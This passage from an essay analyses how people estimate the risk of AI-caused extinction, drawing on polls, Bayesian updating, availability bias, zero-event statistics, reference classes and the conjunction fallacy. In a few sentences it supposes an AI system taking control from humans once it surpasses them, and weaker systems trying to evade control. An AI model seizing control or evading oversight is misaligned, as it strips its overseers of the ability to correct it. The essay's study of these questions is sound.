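Other polls from the same month are inconclusive. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which need not mean extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, reports growing concern, but about the risks of AI in general.

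Concern about AI was already growing before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. Even if a poll's wording stayed the same, researchers would have to separate the effect of one week in September from this longer trend.

Differences between voters also suggest that coverage is not the whole explanation. In YouGov's poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both groups lived through the same weeks of heavy coverage, although they may have followed different outlets. Whom they trusted probably mattered too. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

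### What people name without prompting

A poll that mentions AI brings it to mind for everyone who answers. An open question is a more direct measure of availability, because respondents have to come up with the danger themselves. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. These are some of the results, weighted to represent the adult population:

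| Cause | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory gave similar figures for AI, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. When YouGov offered British respondents a list of causes in 2023, 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in 2024. The difference is more striking because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen only about two causes each, and fewer of them picked climate change than named it in the open survey. Many people apparently find AI a plausible cause of extinction but do not think of it first. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may instead think of it but be afraid of looking silly.

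It is hard to argue from these figures that AI was especially prominent in the public's mind in 2024, but people could still give high estimates when asked. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The wording of a question and its answer scale can greatly affect such numbers. An estimate could also be high because AI is easy to imagine as a threat once someone has mentioned it, which an open question does not measure. An open question also misses some of what came to mind, since someone who thought of AI but ranked it fourth would have left it out.

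A Gallup survey of March 2026 measured Americans' concern about sixteen topics, and AI was not one of them. SmarterArticles argues from AI's absence that Americans do not volunteer it as a worry, but the survey cannot show how many would have done so.

### How far a warning should move an estimate

If a poll had shown that estimates rose after the September warnings, that would not have proved bias. Most people cannot assess an advanced AI system themselves, so it is reasonable for them to take account of what experts say, though it is harder to determine how much their estimates should change in response.

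How far a warning should change someone's probability of a catastrophe depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not. The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by this ratio, and they can then be converted back into a probability. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance has odds of 5 to 95. If a warning is twice as likely when the danger is real, the odds become 10 to 95, and the new probability is 10/105, or about 9.5%.

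It may be easier to picture 1,000 possible worlds, of which 50 are heading for catastrophe and 950 are not. If experts give the warning in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 40% of the safe ones, people hear it in 40 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones. Someone who hears the warning is in one of these 420 worlds, so the chance that theirs is dangerous is 40 out of 420, again about 9.5%.

The same warning changes some estimates more than others:

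| Starting estimate | After evidence twice as likely if the danger is real | After evidence five times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The strength of the September 2026 evidence depended partly on what people already knew. The leaders in AI safety and existential risk who answered a survey that February gave a median estimate of 25%. Hearing that one more specialist put the risk above 10% would have been less informative to people who knew this than to those who thought only outsiders worried about extinction.

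There are reasons to keep the likelihood ratio fairly low. AI companies employ thousands of people, so even if the danger were small, one of them might well resign in alarm and attract a lot of attention. The risk estimates are also rough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such estimates are offering a "gut feeling". For the quarter of Americans who thought the warnings were marketing, the ratio should be close to one, since a company would advertise this way whether or not the danger was real. Those who thought the warnings were sincere had more reason to change their minds, although sincere warnings can be mistaken.

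Reasonable learning differs most from an availability cascade in how readers treat repetition. Five articles about Hubinger's estimate are evidence of only one man's opinion. If a reader treats them as five independent warnings, each twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't, the odds double five times and a 5% estimate becomes 63%. Agreement among several experts is stronger evidence than five articles about one expert, but weaker than agreement among the same number of people who reached their conclusions separately. Christiano and Amodei, for instance, co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, so they may not have formed their views separately.

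The September polls cannot show whether people overreacted in this way, because they did not record the same people's probabilities before and after the news. A large change in a poll could come from a modest change in what people think. Suppose a third of the population puts the risk at 5% and would call anything above 8% "moderate". A warning that doubled their odds would move them all to 9.5%, and the share who saw at least a moderate risk would rise by 33 percentage points.

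### Experiments with AI risk messages

The Harvard event in March 2026 did collect estimates before and after the discussion. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why such AI could cause extinction. A moderator then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

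The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, whose midpoints are 50% and 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents had only seven ranges to choose from, so a small number of people moving up could shift the median into the next range. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

The rise in the mean corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.3, which is less than the doubling in the earlier example. An hour of argument from a specialist could reasonably have that much effect. But this does not show that each person responded reasonably, since overreactions and underreactions can cancel out in an average.

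People who knew less about the subject changed more, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

Both explanations predict this pattern. Newcomers had fewer memories of such warnings, so a talk would make the danger much easier for them to bring to mind. They also had more to learn from the arguments. The decline among the experts came from only two people.

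The answers from before the talk are more informative. People who had heard a great deal about AI risk did not start with noticeably higher estimates than people who had heard little. This counts against a strong availability effect, which would make estimates rise with exposure, though only among people interested enough to attend. Those who attended despite knowing little about the subject may already have been unusually worried.

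The event has other limits as a test. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have given higher answers the second time because they felt that the speaker expected it. Soares also co-wrote both the study and the book that the event was about. Nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the evening.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a larger and better controlled test in 2025. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms. Because Hoes and Gilardi controlled who saw which headlines, they could attribute the difference to the headlines.

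This result is the best evidence that news about AI risk can affect how people see it. But it measures people's concern, not their probability estimates, so it cannot show whether they moved further than the evidence justified. A headline about catastrophe may bring the danger to mind, but readers may also learn something from it, such as that some experts are worried.

To separate these effects, researchers could show one group a single article about Hubinger's estimate and another group five articles about the same estimate, then ask both for a probability. The four extra articles would contain no new evidence, so if the second group gave higher answers, repetition would be the likely reason.

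## Judging from few cases or none

News coverage and films are thought to make people overestimate the danger from AI, but availability could also make them underestimate it, because nobody can remember a human extinction.

Yudkowsky supported this argument in 2008 with evidence from floods. People often refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring its price far below its value. Robert Kates, who studied life on flood plains in 1962, called the people there "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about.

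Protection against small floods can make this worse. Burton and colleagues suggested in 1978 that dams and levees give people a false sense of security, so they take fewer precautions. Floods become rarer but do so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. Suppose a town used to lose $1 million in a flood every five years and now loses $20 million in one every fifty years. Its average loss has doubled from $200,000 to $400,000 a year, although most residents have never seen a flood.

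Yudkowsky concluded that people treat the small hazards they have experienced as a limit on how bad things can get, and may therefore underestimate the risk of extinction. The nearest thing to a precedent may be the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE, which by some estimates left only a few thousand people alive. It happened long before writing, so it is not part of anyone's historical memory.

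Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, later used better data: records of large floods and insurance policies from across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, though the increase was one-third as large. News of a flood therefore seems to affect people, but much less than experiencing one. People in neighbouring towns may also have reasonably inferred that they faced a similar risk.

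Forgetting may not be the only reason for the decline. Recipients of federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance, which could account for some of the initial jump. But Gallagher (2014) points out that homeowners neglected old floods even though the information was summarised in detailed risk maps, which they could consult at any time.

People may also read too much into years without a disaster. Eckles, a business professor quoted by PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, says that people who go a year without a loss decide they had overestimated the danger and buy less insurance, then do the same after the next year without a loss. But a flood-free year is only very weak evidence of safety. It has a probability of 99% if the yearly chance of a flood is 1%, and 98% if the chance is 2%, so it is only about 1.01 times as likely under the lower risk.

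Judgements of extinction risk are harder to test than judgements of flood risk. Floods happen often enough for researchers to know the real risk and show that people underinsure, but nobody knows the real risk of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky himself noted that there were no experiments on the psychology of existential risk. People who cannot remember an example may imagine one instead, and an AI takeover is fairly easy to imagine for anyone who has seen a film about it.

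Neither the XPT's AI experts nor its superforecasters can remember a human extinction, so the lack of such a memory cannot by itself explain the gap between their forecasts. It could help explain the gap only if superforecasters relied more on remembered cases than the experts did.

### Described and experienced risks

People learn about a risk either from a description or from experience, and they seem to treat rare events differently in the two cases. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figures but has vaccinated many children and rarely, if ever, seen either happen, so the parents may worry about the vaccine when the doctor does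 not.

To test this, the researchers gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

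Three of the six problems show the pattern:

| Choice | Chose the gamble after reading a description | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points, or 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points, or 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or losing 3 points for certain | 36% | 72% |

The last problem, a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, is the most like a disaster. The certain loss is slightly better on average. Most students who read the description chose it, as if buying insurance, but most of those who had sampled the buttons chose the gamble.

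One reason is that the students did not sample much. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. An event with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time, so many students never saw the large loss. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its true probability. In the last problem, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

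Recent draws also had more influence than earlier ones. The second half of each student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so this recency effect lowers its influence even among people who have seen it.

Other researchers disagree about whether this is a bias. In 2006 Fox and Hadar suggested that the gap comes from sampling error, because people correctly weigh what they have seen but small samples tend to contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is not the whole explanation. The dispute matters less for an event that has never happened, because nobody's sample contains it.

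This could explain why one person fears a publicised risk and ignores an unprecedented one. Someone who reads that a medicine causes a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 50,000 has a description of the risk, with a number and perhaps a photograph, and may give the risk more weight than it deserves. The same person may live below a dam that has never failed. If nobody describes that danger to them, they have only thousands of uneventful days to judge from, and they give the danger almost no weight.

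People can learn about the risk of AI from experience or from description. Someone who has used chatbots every day for years without harm has long, reassuring experience. If they then read Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction, they also have an alarming description. The experiments do not show which would influence them more. Participants chose between gambles with known odds, in which "rare" meant a probability of 20% or less, and were not asked to estimate a probability.

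The gap might even help explain why AI risk specialists give higher estimates than AI researchers. Many researchers work with these systems daily, as the doctor does with vaccines, while risk specialists spend more of their time reading and writing descriptions of what could go wrong. But no experiment has tested this idea, and the researchers' median of 5% hardly suggests that daily experience has made them ignore the danger.

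### What experts expect from small samples

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a law article about dangerous government research, doubts that training protects experts from these mistakes. One of his cases is the fear that a particle collider could turn the Earth into a tiny, extremely dense ball of "strange matter". He argues that the idea is so unprecedented, and sounds so much like a bad film, that anyone would find it hard to take seriously, including the scientists in charge. Johnson draws on the legal scholar David Dana, who argues that the very complex questions experts deal with push people towards mental shortcuts, and that experts tend to be more overconfident than lay people. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks experts are less prone to such biases. These arguments don't measure how much availability affected any physicist's judgement of a collider.

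There is more direct evidence that experts expect too much of small samples. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) gave a questionnaire to psychologists at two professional meetings. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed a theory with a statistically significant result, meaning one strong enough that chance alone would seldom produce it. The psychologists had to estimate how likely it was that, if the researcher tested another 10 people, their results would also be significant.

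The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 psychologists gave anything between 40% and 60%.

The lower figure follows from the size of the new group. The first result had a z-score of 2.23, which measures how far it lies from what chance would produce on average. If the effect is exactly as large as it looked, halving the sample divides the expected z-score by the square root of two, to about 1.58. The second result must reach 1.645 to count as significant, which is slightly above the expected score, so the researcher has slightly less than an even chance of success.

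Another question concerned a doctoral student who had found a surprising effect in 40 animals. Of 75 psychologists, 66 said the student should repeat the study, and the median recommendation was 20 animals. With 20 animals, the student would have only slightly more than an even chance of a significant result, even if the effect was real.

Tversky and Kahneman then asked what the student should do if the 20 new animals showed the same effect about two-thirds as strongly, too weakly to be statistically significant. The most popular answer, chosen by 30 people, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. Chance could easily have produced this difference, so it needed no further explanation.

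The name "law of small numbers" is a joke about the law of large numbers, under which a very large random sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. People behave as if this were true of small samples too. This error is a form of representativeness, because they expect a sample to look like its source.

Small samples vary a lot, so the first few results are often misleading. If four of the first five infants in a study prefer the same toy, a psychologist may feel that a real preference is emerging, but infants choosing at random between two toys would produce a split at least that uneven three times in eight. Someone who does not expect this variation will be overconfident in the early pattern. When later results differ, they find a reason for the difference instead of learning how unreliable small samples are, so experience does not correct the mistake.

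Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, calls the original 1971 article "shockingly sparse" on its method and sample. He knew of no replication in the five decades since, though he was approving plans for one with lay participants. Bishop, Thompson and Parker provide some related support in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*. They trained 100 people from science and social science backgrounds to judge whether two samples came from the same population. Participants improved with practice, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples. So the error seems to be real and partly correctable, though nobody should rely on the exact size of the 1971 results.

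When disasters are rare, the error of expecting a few cases to reflect the true risk is likely to make people feel safe. If each use of a technology has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, ten uses in a row will still go well 35% of the time. Anyone who judges the risk from those ten uses alone will conclude that it is close to zero.

### What a record without disasters supports

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate an upper bound on the probability of a disaster from a record with no disasters. Suppose a disaster has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that none of the trials ends in disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%.

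With ten trials and no disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 26%. If the true risk were 26%, ten safe trials in a row would happen only one time in twenty. A higher risk would therefore be hard to reconcile with the record, but any lower risk, including zero, remains plausible.

For larger numbers, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 cases and urge surgeons to remember it when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out a death rate much above 5%, but the rate could still be close to that.

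The rule of three gives an upper bound on a risk rather than a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for being deliberately pessimistic, because the pessimism builds up when someone combines several such bounds. Laplace's rule gives an estimate instead. It adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary safe trial to the record, so ten safe trials give (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1 in 12.

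| Trials without a disaster | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 in 12 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 in 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 1,002 |

Laplace's rule assumes that, before the first trial, every risk from 0% to 100% was equally likely, which people rarely believe. After ten safe trials, the rule gives a 48% chance of at least one disaster in the next ten, which would be far too high for a new kind of kettle. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, start instead from what people already know about the risk. That is sensible, but with only ten trials the answer depends heavily on the starting point, which is what people disagree about in the case of AI.

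The space shuttle shows both how useful the method is and how it can go wrong. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. Those missions gave an upper bound of about 12% on the risk of losing a shuttle per flight, and Laplace's rule gave an estimate of 1 in 26. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the 12% bound was reasonable. But *Challenger* took off on an unusually cold morning, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals that failed. The earlier flights had been in warmer weather, so they were not a good guide to that one.

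*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing catastrophic risks in public debate, compares AI with the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, where the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that decision-makers often have to use rough, disputed probabilities from expert opinion, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ignore AI risk until there are statistics, but it does not help decision-makers choose which expert's estimate to use.

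For AI, the contested assumption is that the trials are comparable. Counting each new generation of leading models as a trial gives perhaps ten trials, too few to rule out much. Counting each released model instead gives perhaps a thousand trials from the same history, which lowers the upper bound to 0.3% per release. Choosing a reference class raises other difficulties, but the choice of what to count as a trial can by itself change the bound almost a hundredfold.

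A more serious problem is that later systems are more capable than earlier ones. Suppose an AI system can take control from humans only once it is better than they are at planning, persuasion and computer security. No system below that level could take control, whatever its makers did, so a thousand safe releases would be almost no evidence about whether the first system above it was safe. Someone who expects the danger to grow gradually can learn much more from the same record, because on that view weaker systems should already have caused smaller disasters.

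In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) suggest testing a theory of a catastrophe against the smaller, more common accidents it predicts. For example, if a theory of AI takeover also predicts that weaker systems will frequently try to evade control, finding such attempts would support the theory, and not finding them would count somewhat against it.

Nobody could ever record human extinction, so people looking back always find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was low or they were lucky. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this point about particle colliders in 2005. It weakens the argument that humanity must be fairly safe because it has lasted so long, but not the evidence from smaller disasters, which leave survivors to record them.

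### When the argument may be wrong

Where there is no useful record, experts often work out a probability from theory. Ord and his co-authors point out that such a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first term covers the case in which the experts are right, and the second covers the case in which they have made a mistake.

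Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, you put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway is about one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

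A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make such mistakes too, even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

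Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk of producing dangerous strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities that small.

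The collider analysis was flawed because it ignored Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survival. They noticed the mistake only after the machine had been running for five years. Correcting it gave an even lower limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in an argument for safety does not necessarily mean that there is danger.

The estimate therefore depends on P(X|not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give it. In the first example, someone who put it at one in a billion could keep the report's figure almost unchanged. Physicists who see no plausible way for a collider to destroy the Earth may well choose a value that low. Such a value is harder to defend for AI, because many researchers find a mechanism for catastrophe plausible.

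Some very low estimates are sound. Yudkowsky notes that a lottery ticket can have a one in 100 million chance of winning, since the ticket sellers would go bankrupt if the mathematics were wrong. But when an expert calls something a million to one without supporting data or a precise, well-tested model, Yudkowsky's rough guess is that the true odds are closer to 20 to 1.

Here is what the formula does to three invented estimates of an AI catastrophe. Each has a 10% chance of resting on a flawed argument, and in each case the probability is 5% if the argument fails:

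| Estimate if the argument is sound | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 90.5% |

The lowest estimate rises about 500-fold, while the middle one hardly changes. The highest falls by less than ten percentage points, but this raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to almost 1 in 10. The formula is a reason to doubt extreme confidence in either direction, including Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. It also applies to the seven XPT participants who gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, since even an argument that seems to prove something impossible could be wrong.

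The 5% probability assumed after a failed argument is arbitrary, and people on each side would choose a different number. At 0.1%, the lowest estimate rises to about 0.01% instead of 0.5%. At 60%, the highest falls only to about 96%. So two people can agree on the formula and on how often experts make mistakes and still disagree widely about the risk.

Several independent arguments can justify more confidence than one. A later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would keep an electric charge that made them easier to rule out, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that still exist. There is danger only if all of these arguments fail. If three arguments for AI safety each had a 10% chance of failing, and were independent, all three would fail only 1 time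 in 1,000. But if they all assume that engineers will notice a dangerous system in time, one mistake could defeat them together. The same is true of arguments for doom that all assume a system will pursue its goals whatever the consequences.

The formula is also limited because it corrects an estimate produced by an argument, and many forecasts of AI catastrophe do not come from any single argument. A superforecaster who answers 0.4% may have started with a much lower number and raised it to allow for being wrong. Correcting that answer again would count the same doubt twice. One has to ask forecasters how they reached an estimate to know whether it needs correcting.

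Yudkowsky calls research on overconfidence "dangerous knowledge" because it is tempting to apply it only to opponents. In an example from his own past, he gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2008 he could no longer say where those numbers had come from.

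## Resemblance, base rates and detailed scenarios

Someone with no record of AI catastrophes to consult can still ask what one would resemble. If they rely on representativeness, they answer that easier question instead of "How probable is this?"

The more representative of two behaviours can be the less common one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students whether divorcing more than four times or voting Democratic was more representative of a Hollywood actress, and 65% chose the divorces. When they asked other students which was more common among actresses, 83% chose voting Democratic. The students had a good idea of the frequencies, but repeated divorce fitted their picture of an actress better. Mistakes happen when people use this fit to judge frequency.

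An AI catastrophe also resembles a familiar film plot, in which a machine turns on its makers. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball (2026) argues that the AI industry has taken advantage of a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and that this helps explain why people accept its warnings of extinction so readily. Ball says he objects to the framing and not the numbers, so his argument gives no reason to prefer 1% to Evan Hubinger's 10%. The resemblance to a film can also make people dismiss the danger as silly, as Johnson thought physicists might do with strange matter. Screenwriters choose plots that entertain, so the film's existence is hardly evidence for or against the danger.

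### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters can use resemblance more carefully by starting from the base rate in a reference class and adjusting it for what is special about the new case. For AI, the starting estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class. The table applies Laplace's rule to three records. The counts in the first two rows are round numbers for illustration.

| Reference class | Record | Starting estimate |
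|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | 0 of 1,000 caused human extinction | 0.1% |
| Predictions that the world was about to end | 0 of 100 came true | 1% |
| Other human species that lived at the same time as ours | 5 of 5 died out | 86% |

Pinker's comparison of AI with the Y2K bug belongs in the second row. Most failed prophets relied on scripture or number patterns, and their predictions have little in common with a warning about AI except the conclusion. Their example shows that people can be sincere, confident and wrong about the end of the world, so sincerity alone should not count for much. But the record could only ever contain failures, because nobody would have survived a correct prediction to record it. Y2K is also an awkward example of a failed prediction, because governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the fault before the deadline, and people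 still disagree about whether it was a false alarm or a disaster that programmers prevented.

The row for technologies has a similar weakness. People who worry about AI worry about its ability to make plans of its own, which no earlier invention had. A sceptic can reply that every new technology has some feature that earlier ones lacked.

The last row is a version of a common argument about chimpanzees. Their fate depends on humans, who are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee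 in many environments, so culture and technology may matter as much as intelligence. Above all, people can control much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

The record of five out of five also depends on defining the class narrowly. Researchers still argue about why the Neanderthals disappeared, and some Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors. A class of all the less intelligent animals that have lived alongside humans would include rats and pigeons, which have done well. If the question is about losing power rather than dying out, colonised peoples become relevant, since many lost control of their land but survived.

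An average across reference classes still depends on which classes the forecaster includes. The three estimates in the table average 29%, but without the last row the average is about 0.5%. A forecaster can do better by asking why the outcome happened in each class and whether the same causes apply to AI. Stronger groups displaced weaker ones because they had their own aims and the weaker groups could not control them. This class is therefore a good guide to AI only if advanced AI will also have its own aims and escape control, which is most of what people disagree about.

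Carlsmith writes that his own argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such specific visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong. The same doubt applies to detailed visions in which everything goes well.

### The conjunction fallacy

People often judge a specific story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

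Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. In general, P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). The students apparently judged how well each description fitted Linda, and adding feminism improved the fit.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the mistake obvious. They showed 58 students an argument for each answer, and 65% were more convinced by Linda's resemblance to a feminist than by the fact that some bank tellers are not feminists. When they offered a choice of bets, 56% still bet on the feminist bank teller. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error when they rated the probabilities on a scale.

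Expertise in the subject did not protect people much either. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising doctors descriptions of patients, including a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked the doctors to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Most of those who later discussed their answers were surprised and dismayed.

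The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both the same suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

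The added detail made the story less probable but raised the estimate more than threefold. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people think about how likely a suspension would be if the Soviet Union invaded, and that this fairly high probability raises their estimate of both events happening.

The effect was smaller in a question about oil. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to a dramatic rise in oil prices followed by such a fall. A large fall in consumption probably brings higher prices to mind anyway, so mentioning them adds little. In other experiments too, mentioning a cause or motive raised estimates most when it was plausible but did not come to mind at once.

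This matters for AI because many people cannot immediately think of a way for software to kill everyone. A story that supplies one could raise their estimate a great deal, and some of that increase may be reasonable, since anyone who gave a low estimate only because they could not think of a route has learned something useful. The two groups in Istanbul cannot both have been right on average, but their answers do not show whether 0.47% was too high or 0.14% too low.

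Even a threefold effect would not explain the whole eightfold gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters. Because both groups answered the same question, the effect could explain part of the gap only if the experts had encountered more detailed stories beforehand and still remembered them.

### Frequencies and the word "and"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1991 that errors like this shrink or disappear when people think about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. He and Ralph Hertwig later described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. With this wording, the error disappeared. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found in 1983 that asking about frequencies greatly reduced it.

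*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) recounts the argument that followed. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that frequencies help people notice that one group contains the other, but only when they see both groups. They therefore asked some students to estimate the number of "bank tellers" and others to estimate the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". The average estimate was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists".

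Hertwig objected in 1997 that "and" is ambiguous. For example, a party invitation to "friends and colleagues" isn't meant only for colleagues who are also friends. In his experiment, students estimated on average that 132 out of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". For "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate was 125. Nearly a third of the students who saw the "and" version asked what it meant.

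Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Each student saw only one of the wordings below and estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit it. Some students also made estimates for other groups, such as high school teachers.

| Wording | One other group | No other group | Five other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
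| Joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

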